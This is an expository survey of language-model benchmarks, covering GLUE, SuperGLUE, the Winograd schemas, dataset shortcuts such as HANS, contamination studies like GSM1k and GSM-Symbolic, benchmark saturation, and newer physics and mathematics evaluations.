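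*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes a stricter comparison that may reveal more. It allows only the kinds of mapping needed to turn one animal's responses into another's, and the mapping must work both from network to brain and from brain to network. A network passes if its responses can't be told apart from another animal's under these mappings. This test could detect details of how a network works that a one-way fit can miss, such as the rule by which a unit turns its input into a response. Networks could still predict the brain well under this test.

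## Language understanding tests: GLUE, SuperGLUE and the Winograd schemas

Bowers and colleagues wanted vision researchers to change one feature of an image at a time and see which features a network relies on. Language researchers had been running experiments of this kind since 2018, on tests that programs would soon pass. By early 2021, programs had beaten the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language tests. Their accuracy had also risen from chance level to about 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which its designers thought would require common sense. The experiments showed that high-scoring programs got many of their answers from rules that no careful reader would accept.

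These tests no longer separate current models. Programs took more than 20 years to exceed human performance on MNIST but only one or two on GLUE, according to NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*.

### A replacement for conversation

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as thinking if an interrogator can't tell it from a person after a long typed conversation. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), agree that machines should be judged by their behaviour but object to using conversation as the test. To pass, a machine has to lie about things like its height and its parents. Conversation is also easy to fake, because people are forgiving listeners. ELIZA, a program from 1966, fooled some people into thinking they were talking to a psychiatrist. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of Turing's test, judges had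 five minutes to get past a program's stock jokes and small talk, and two judges could disagree about the same transcript.

Levesque and colleagues wanted a test that any English-speaking adult could pass and that needed no expert to mark it. One candidate already existed, textual entailment, also called natural language inference. The test-taker reads a sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it. For example:

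- Premise: Norway's most famous painting, "The Scream" by Edvard Munch, was recovered Saturday.
- Hypothesis: Edvard Munch painted "The Scream".

The answer is yes, but "follows" is imprecise. Most people would also agree that the recovered painting was worth more than $1,000, although the premise doesn't strictly imply it.

Their alternative is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

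A contestant gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that the two sentences share, such as word order, points to the same noun in both, so relying on it gives the right answer exactly half the time. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations could settle. In one rejected sentence, a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast". "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so the designers replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They hoped the test was "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would not help much.

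The organisers ran the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report that six systems entered and none got past the first round. The best scored 58%.

### GLUE and BERT

GLUE collected nine existing tasks and ranked systems by their average score. Some tasks asked whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive or whether two questions meant the same thing. Four were inference tasks, one of them made from Winograd schemas. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included tasks with little training data, such as the Winograd task with its 634 examples, because they wanted to favour systems that could carry knowledge of English from one task to another over those built for a single task.

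The design worked. Six months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented a network from Google that learns in two stages. In pretraining, the network reads a large amount of ordinary text with some words hidden and learns to predict them by reducing

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i \in H} \log P(w_i \mid \text{visible words})$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden positions and $w_i$ the word at position $i$. This is the surprisal that psychologists compare with reading times, except that BERT also sees the words after the gap. (BERT had a second pretraining task, about which sentences follow each other.) No one has to label anything, so the supply of training text is almost unlimited. In the second stage, fine-tuning, researchers add one output layer and train the network a little more on the labelled examples of a particular task.

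BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above the previous best, and set records on eleven language tasks, including question answering. When GLUE appeared, systems scored about 56%, close to guessing, on RTE, an inference task with only 2,500 training examples. By the summer of 2019, pretrained systems had reached 86.3%.

GLUE let researchers compare systems on the same nine tasks, where one pretrained network beat systems designed for each task separately. The idea of pretraining came from earlier work. ELMo and OpenAI's first GPT had used it, and computer vision researchers had been reusing ImageNet networks for years. Pretraining is as good an example of a method that transfers as residual connections, and training for today's language models still begins with it.

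### Overtaking the human baseline

| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | GLUE | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN (Microsoft) | GLUE | 83.9 | 87.1 |
| 6 June 2019 | Improved MT-DNN | GLUE | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | GLUE | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa (Microsoft) | SuperGLUE | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 6 January 2021 | Several DeBERTa models combined | SuperGLUE | 90.3 | 89.8 |

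Microsoft announced that the June 2019 result surpassed the estimate for human performance. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, had estimated that figure at 87.1 by hiring crowd workers, showing them 20 examples of each task and taking the majority vote of five workers per question. They called the estimate conservative. BERT beat these workers by a wide margin at spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, but it had trained on 364,000 examples, and Nangia and Bowman could not work out from the data what rule the labels followed. With only 500 training examples, BERT did worse than the workers on this task too, and its GLUE average fell to 68.5.

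The timing also depended heavily on GLUE's Winograd task. Until May 2019, no system had beaten the 65.1% scored by always giving the most common answer. In June, one reached 89.0% with the help of extra training examples that its makers generated by rule. That jump adds 2.7 points to an average of nine tasks, and it probably accounts for most of the 3.7 points that MT-DNN gained in those two weeks. The margin over the human baseline was only half a point.

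Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, had already prepared a replacement. They invited proposals for harder tasks, received about 30 and ended up with eight tasks, including RTE and a version of the Winograd schemas. At first, people outscored the best program by nearly 20 points. Wang and colleagues expected that significant progress would need "substantive innovations" in several areas of machine learning, and that the remaining gaps on RTE and the Winograd schemas would be hard to close. Programs passed the human average after 19 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes a modified BERT with 1.5 billion parameters and credits its larger size with a significant part of the gain. A Google system passed the human average at about the same time, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

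*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that passing the human average did not mean beating people at every task. The DeBERTa model that scored 89.9 was ahead on three of the eight tasks and behind on five. Its biggest lead, 9 points, came on MultiRC, a reading test on which the human baseline marked every answer to a question correctly only 51.9% of the time. Without MultiRC, people lead by 1.2 points on average.

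*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the table with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and put people ahead by 88.7 to 87.6. But it also included two diagnostic sets that don't count towards the official score. On the eight scored tasks alone, the combined DeBERTa models come out ahead with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

A lead of a tenth of a point over the human score means little. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), SuperGLUE's makers measured several of the human scores on 100 questions each. If the true score is 90%, chance alone moves such a measurement by about 3 points.

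### Answering with half the question

An inference question should be impossible to answer without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to answer from the hypothesis alone, which it received as an unordered collection of single words and neighbouring pairs. The program had to decide whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither (neutral). On SNLI, a dataset with about 550,000 items, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

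The clues came from how people had written the items. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph's caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They wrote quickly and fell into habits. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote that there were at least three people on the dock (true), that the woman was selling the sticks to support her family (possibly true) and that she was not accepting any money for them (false).

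The easiest way to write a true sentence about a photograph from its caption is to make the caption vaguer. To write one that is merely possible, it is easiest to add a motive, and a false one can be written with "not" or "nobody". False sentences also mention sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, and cats, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have made these patterns stronger. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

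Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measure how much a word $w$ gives away about a label $l$ by

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

If "nobody" occurred in 200 hypotheses and 190 of them were contradictions, a program that labeled every hypothesis containing the word a contradiction would be right on 95% of those items, compared with a third for guessing. No single word occurs often enough to explain a score of 67%, but many words give similar clues, and so does sentence length.

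Poliak and colleagues tested a neural network on ten inference datasets, giving it only the hypothesis from each pair. On six of them, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where workers only judged existing pairs, the network did no better than that baseline. But it beat the baseline by 21 points on one dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, so shortcuts do not come only from careless writers.

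These shortcuts appear in both the training and test data, like the imaginary clerk's thick-penned sevens in MNIST, but a good program need not use them. To find out whether the leading systems did, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test questions into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only program had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such systems rely heavily on the shortcuts. That seems right, but the 72.7% is also evidence that the system was reading the premise, since the hypothesis-only program got every hard question wrong.

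### When every word matches

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed a more direct test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that programs label a hypothesis as following from a premise whenever the premise contains all its words. This rule correctly labels "The actor paid the judge" as following from "The judge was paid by the actor", but would also label it as following from "The actor was paid by the judge", which is wrong.

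McCoy and colleagues used templates to write 30,000 pairs, called HANS, that test this rule and two narrower versions of it. In half the pairs the rule gives the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one. They then tested four systems trained on MultiNLI. BERT, the best of them, had scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test:

| Rule | Example where it misleads | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when it misleads |
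|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| The words appear in an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| The words form a complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so BERT's 4% means that it was consistently following the wrong rule. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether or not the rule gave the wrong answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

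The likely cause was the training data. MultiNLI's training set contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Other experiments had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when the two changed places. To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI score did not fall.

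It is unclear whether the extra training taught BERT to read more carefully. When the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of that training, BERT handled several of the missing kinds well but scored 0% on one. Its training had included many passive sentences from which the hypothesis didn't follow, and it seems to have learned to answer that nothing follows from a passive sentence. The extra training also raised its accuracy on misleading comparisons from an unrelated dataset, from 28% to 73% on short ones but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

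McCoy and colleagues predicted a specific error, found it, traced it to the training examples, and changed the error by changing those examples. This is a modest but real explanation of how one machine behaviour arises. The system they investigated came from the GLUE leaderboard, but the leaderboard did not reveal the error.

### Did later models stop using shortcuts?

There is some evidence of improvement. GLUE included a diagnostic set hand-written by experts, and its designers checked that hypothesis-only programs did no better than chance on it. In July 2019, when programs had passed the human average on GLUE overall, the best program scored 0.42 on the diagnostic set and people scored 0.80, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 1. Eighteen months later, the combined DeBERTa models reached 87% of the human score, although SuperGLUE had by then reduced the diagnostic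 set's labels from three to two.

The shortcuts remained in the data, however. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" still signal contradictions in SNLI. Its remedy is to train a second program on the hypotheses alone and give less weight to the examples that this program classifies easily. Removing the remedy lowers accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. If the method works as intended, reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts barely changes its score.

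Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the items, and programs that saw only the hypothesis still did well. A program trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the items written by different models share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' items.

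*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which newer models still exploited word overlap, though those models are now old. A perfect score on HANS from a current model would not settle whether it still relies on word overlap, because HANS has been public since 2019 and 30,000 similar examples were enough to teach BERT to pass it. Progress on the diagnostic set suggests that later models depended less on the crudest shortcuts, but the main scores can't show how much less.

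### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

Douglas Hofstadter had once believed that playing chess required thought, and he was more cautious about assuming the same of resolving pronouns. In February 2011 he warned Davis by email that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources.

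The graduate student was Vid Kocijan. In May 2019 he and his colleagues used a pretrained model to score 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a joint account by people who set the challenge and the person who first came close to beating it.

Some 37 of the 273 sentences were easier than the designers had intended, because ordinary word associations give the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the owner must get "it" repaired. "It" is the roof, since people don't repair trees. Kocijan and colleagues also report an analysis by Yanai Elazar and others, which found that models did significantly worse after correcting for lenient scoring, leftover clues and answers leaking in from huge training sets.

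They conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, a machine would have to as well. Newell, Shaw and Simon made the same mistake about chess. The finding about the task is that a program can resolve most of these pronouns with what it learns from predicting text and some practice on similar sentences.

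When programs passed GLUE's human baseline, its designers, Wang and colleagues, wrote that there was still plenty of room for progress towards the benchmark's goals, but that GLUE could no longer measure that progress. Raji and colleagues object to the goals themselves, because the designers presented a handful of existing datasets as a general test of language understanding.

It is less clear that the winning programs had no common sense at all. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, worried about programs that imitate intelligent behaviour with "cheap tricks". Always answering "yes" when the words match is certainly such a trick, but learning from billions of words which things fit inside which others is harder to dismiss as one. Kocijan and colleagues reply that a model fine-tuned on pronouns may be able to use such knowledge only for pronouns. That is a fair objection to the systems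 of 2019, but they concede that Elazar's analysis doesn't cover models that solve the schemas without such training. Those models would have to be tested on whether they can use the same knowledge for other tasks, such as packing a suitcase.

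## School and mathematics tests for language models: contamination, preparation and real ability

Once language models had passed SuperGLUE, researchers relied more on questions like those people face at school. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren, were among the most influential tests from 2022 to 2024. Models' scores on both have risen from little better than guessing to nearly the highest possible.

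A model can get a high score on a school or mathematics test in at least three ways, and we can't tell which from the score alone. It may have memorised the questions, which have been on the web for years. It may have practised on thousands of similar questions. Or it may have the ability the test is meant to measure.

### From guessing to the ceiling

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020. It has about 14,000 test questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 44% that year, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023.

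OpenAI's GSM8K followed in 2021, with 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The problems need only the four basic operations, but the solver has to pick the right ones and do them in the right order.

Early language models were bad at grade-school maths problems, partly because they tried to answer straight away. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave models a few examples with worked solutions, and the models then wrote out their own steps before answering. This "chain-of-thought" prompting raised the GSM8K score of Google's largest model from 18% to 57%. By June 2024 the top models scored above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang,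 Da and colleagues, 2024).

The same has happened with harder tests. Three OpenAI models now lead *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, with 90.4%, 90.0% and 89.9%. The test has 602 questions, so first and third place are three questions apart.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on this kind of crowding. They compare the gap between the best score on a benchmark, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, with the gap that chance might produce:

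$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of test questions. If the five leaders are level, the index $S$ is 1, and it approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 upwards.

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems on which the top score was 99.2% and the fifth-highest was 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so $SE$ is $\sqrt{(0.0079 + 0.0177)/22.4}$, or 3.4 percentage points. The one-point gap between the two scores is about 0.3 times $SE$, which gives an index of 0.92.

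Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of $n$, rather than by $n$ as in ordinary statistics, so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate their results. With the ordinary formula, the standard error for MATH-500 is only 0.7 points and the index drops to 0.14, which counts as low saturation. (Even then, a gap of 1.4 standard errors is too small to say with confidence which model is better.) They report that switching to the ordinary formula keeps the benchmarks in much the same order but leaves only 18% of them in the same saturation category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

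Akhtar and colleagues counted 29 of 60 language benchmarks as having high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ reduces the standard error in the formula. The index also ignores how high the scores are. LiveBench gets 0.99 although its top models all score around 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

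They also found that benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and concluded that secrecy alone gives no lasting protection. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, far too few to settle the matter. Secrecy is meant to stop models from memorising the answers, and a secret test can still saturate because models have learned to do its tasks.

### New problems in the old style

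The most direct way to detect memorised questions is to test models on new ones, as Recht and colleagues did with new photographs for ImageNet. To create GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI, and kept them private.

The researchers tried to make the new problems no harder than the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute speed test, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. These checks make the comparison cleaner than the one for ImageNet, where the new photographs turned out to be harder.

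The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or nothing. The scores of some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard dropped substantially, which Zhang and colleagues call evidence of Goodhart's law. With ImageNet, every model had lost accuracy but their ranking had stayed the same. Here the losses differed between model families, so the original test can rank a worse model above a better one.

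Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems tended to drop further on the new problems. The relationship accounts for only about a third of the variation ($r^2 = 0.36$, calculated on ranks), so there were probably other causes.

But the drops were small compared with the scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no inflation. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company removed test questions from the training data of its largest model alone. They suspect that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, contamination matters less on an easy test as models improve, though it could still matter a great deal on a hard one.

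### Different numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, drew a much harsher conclusion. This group at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with other names and numbers but the same reasoning. They also made versions with two extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a remark that has no bearing on the answer. These are the scores of four of their 25 models:

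| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and an irrelevant remark adds that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that language models try to reproduce the steps of similar problems in their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

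The drop from new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

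They also tried to find out what was going wrong. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short Python program to do the calculation, so the problem was apparently arithmetic. A smaller Google model, gemma-2b, improved when it first had to list the given quantities under a heading, which suggests that it had been mixing up which number belonged to what. Copying familiar patterns seemed the best explanation for only two of the eight models.

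A drop that fails a significance test may still be real, and a small one would be hard to detect with only 100 original problems. But Mirzadeh and colleagues had already conceded that their result stops being significant under the assumptions of an earlier critic, Desi Ivanova. They replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. That seems wrong, because part of their main point was that the scores fell.

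The irrelevant remarks are stronger evidence, and Długosz and colleagues leave them out. When these remarks were added, GPT-4o lost 32 points and Phi-3.5-mini lost 60, far more than chance could explain. School problems rarely mention anything irrelevant, so a pupil might also assume that the small kiwis matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined schoolchild who truly understands mathematics, and real children might do worse. Other mistakes are harder to explain this way. When one problem gave the current prices of some school supplies, asked what they cost now, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

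The table also shows how much the results depended on the model. Two extra conditions cut Phi-3.5-mini's score roughly in half but hardly affected o1-preview, so it is unlikely that both were failing at reasoning in the same way. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the 2026 retest used the same ones, so the kiwi result is evidence about the language models of 2024. Current models have to be judged on newer evidence, most of which comes from far harder problems.

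### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also score highly without having seen any of the test questions, if its makers have trained it on the same kind of question. From late 2023 many developers did this openly, for example by mixing questions and answers into the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare this practice to athletes training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare.

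Their remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. They took 56 openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters and estimated how much computation had gone into training each one. Then they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation, $r$ is the accuracy from guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

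At first this advantage was large. The researchers then trained all 56 models a little more, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage disappeared:

| Test | Advantage of newer models, in points | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
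| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) are useful comparisons with MMLU because researchers normally score them without showing the model a list of options labelled A to D. Instead, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one. Scored this way, old and new models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 points on HellaSwag. The gap appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, and it vanished from MMLU when they scored that test by answer probability.

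Contamination doesn't explain this pattern well, because memorised answers would have helped in either format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. An MMLU score therefore combines knowledge with skill at a particular exam format.

Equal preparation also changed the rankings. Beforehand, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and Pythia, a family of research models trained on curated text, scored no better than chance on MMLU. With equal preparation, all three families performed about equally well for a given amount of computation. The apparent improvement in accuracy per unit of computation since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

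Models still improved as developers used more computation, which this comparison holds constant. Smaller models also became more capable. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion, and is much cheaper to run. Outsiders can rarely apply the method to a company's private model, because they would have to retrain it.

Training a model on 600,000 mathematics problems prepares it for GSM8K, but presumably also teaches it some mathematics. Equal preparation therefore shows that older models could catch up with the same training, but not that the training taught only exam technique. The multiple-choice results are more convincing evidence of exam technique, because changing the format leaves the subject matter the same.

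The same experiment bears on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until they had used about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations in training, and then improved quickly. After practice on 64,000 questions, the improvement began at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, roughly a twentieth as many, and the scores fitted a straight line well when plotted against the logarithm of computation. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but on MMLU the jump remained under more gradual scoring. It seems that small models already had some of the knowledge but could not yet handle the test's format. The researchers reached this modest explanation of one behaviour by changing the training and observing how the jump shifted.

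### What the names of the tests promise

MMLU is not the only test that measures something other than what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these papers, 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave evidence that the test measured this ability, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

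These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately on how to classify it. But even after a large correction to the 16%, most benchmark papers would still lack a basic check on whether the differences they report could be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how reusing a human exam can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. An AIME score therefore does not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers, which were one of the problems Długosz and colleagues found in GSM-Symbolic.

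In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that they often agreed as well between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same ability. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests measured different things, a model's rank on one reasoning test should predict its rank on other reasoning tests better than its rank on knowledge tests. The tests may measure the same thing under different names, or one common factor may lie behind many scores. In some cases, tests that shared a format agreed better than tests meant to measure the same ability. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked their reasoning scores more closely than it tracked their scores on other bias tests.

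Hardt's warning that a ranking over many tasks behaves like an election is easy to illustrate. Suppose models A and B take five tasks and the leaderboard orders them by average rank. A wins three tasks and B wins two, so A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then somebody adds a weaker model, C:

| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
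| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and C comes last overall. MMLU avoids this problem by averaging percentages, which don't change when another model is added. But the result then depends on the mix of questions. GLUE had the same weakness, as its small Winograd task showed.

### Problems nobody had published answers to

The best way to rule out memorised answers is to set problems whose answers aren't available anywhere. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer. Most of the answers are numbers or sets of numbers that would be very hard to guess.

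OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex harness, solved 49 of the 50 at an average of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Each system had one attempt at the full set, so the difference between the top two could be luck. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two open-weight models solved 27 and 21. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists checked and found mistakes in their own solutions.

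One problem starts from a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asks for the corresponding result in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically near points where they are ill-behaved. Astra and Opus got the problem right, but Gemini and one of the open models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues would expect this kind of mistake from a system that imitates its training data.

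The test has some limitations. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their own answers, so a few solutions could have leaked. The organisers mostly invited people they knew. They also describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends existing results with known techniques. But they asked for the hardest problems the specialists could think of, and did not select problems to suit AI.

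Memory plays a large part. Astra and Opus still solved 46 problems each without web access, although many of the problems need detailed formulas from research papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. This isn't harmful contamination, because a physicist also has to know the formulas or look them up, and knowing the five-dimensional formula doesn't give you the four-dimensional answer.

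The change has been quick. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reported that the best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, left most of its research-level problems unsolved. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the problems were different, but the choice of problems is unlikely to explain such a large change.

Mathematics provides even stronger evidence, since AI has solved problems whose answers nobody knew. Chandra and colleagues mention two important ones. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI released a proof in September 2026 that they can. The other problem concerns percolation. If each link in an infinite grid is open with a certain probability, the open links form an infinite cluster when that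 probability is above some critical value. Mathematicians had long conjectured that no such cluster exists exactly at the critical value, and an AI proof now establishes this in every dimension from two upwards. Both proofs have formal versions that a computer can check step by step.

A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist when it was trained. Practice with an exam format does not help much, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. A model's new proof may well draw on ideas from earlier papers, as human mathematicians' proofs do.

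However, a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the systems fail, because people hear mostly about the successes. TheoPhysEval complements such a list by fixing its 50 problems before the test and reporting every result. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that the improvement since GSM8K is mostly real, even though many individual scores were inflated.

They also count against the broad claim in GSM-Symbolic, at least for current systems. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process of an agent using logical steps to reach a new goal. A valid proof of an open conjecture consists of logical steps towards a result that nobody had reached before. The definition explicitly covers machines and doesn't require the process to resemble human thought.

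Part of language models' reasoning ability comes from the competition over school mathematics. Chain-of-thought prompting had some of its most striking early results on GSM8K, and developers later trained models such as o1 to write out long chains of reasoning without being prompted. The technique clearly transfers, since it now helps with physics, programming and much else.

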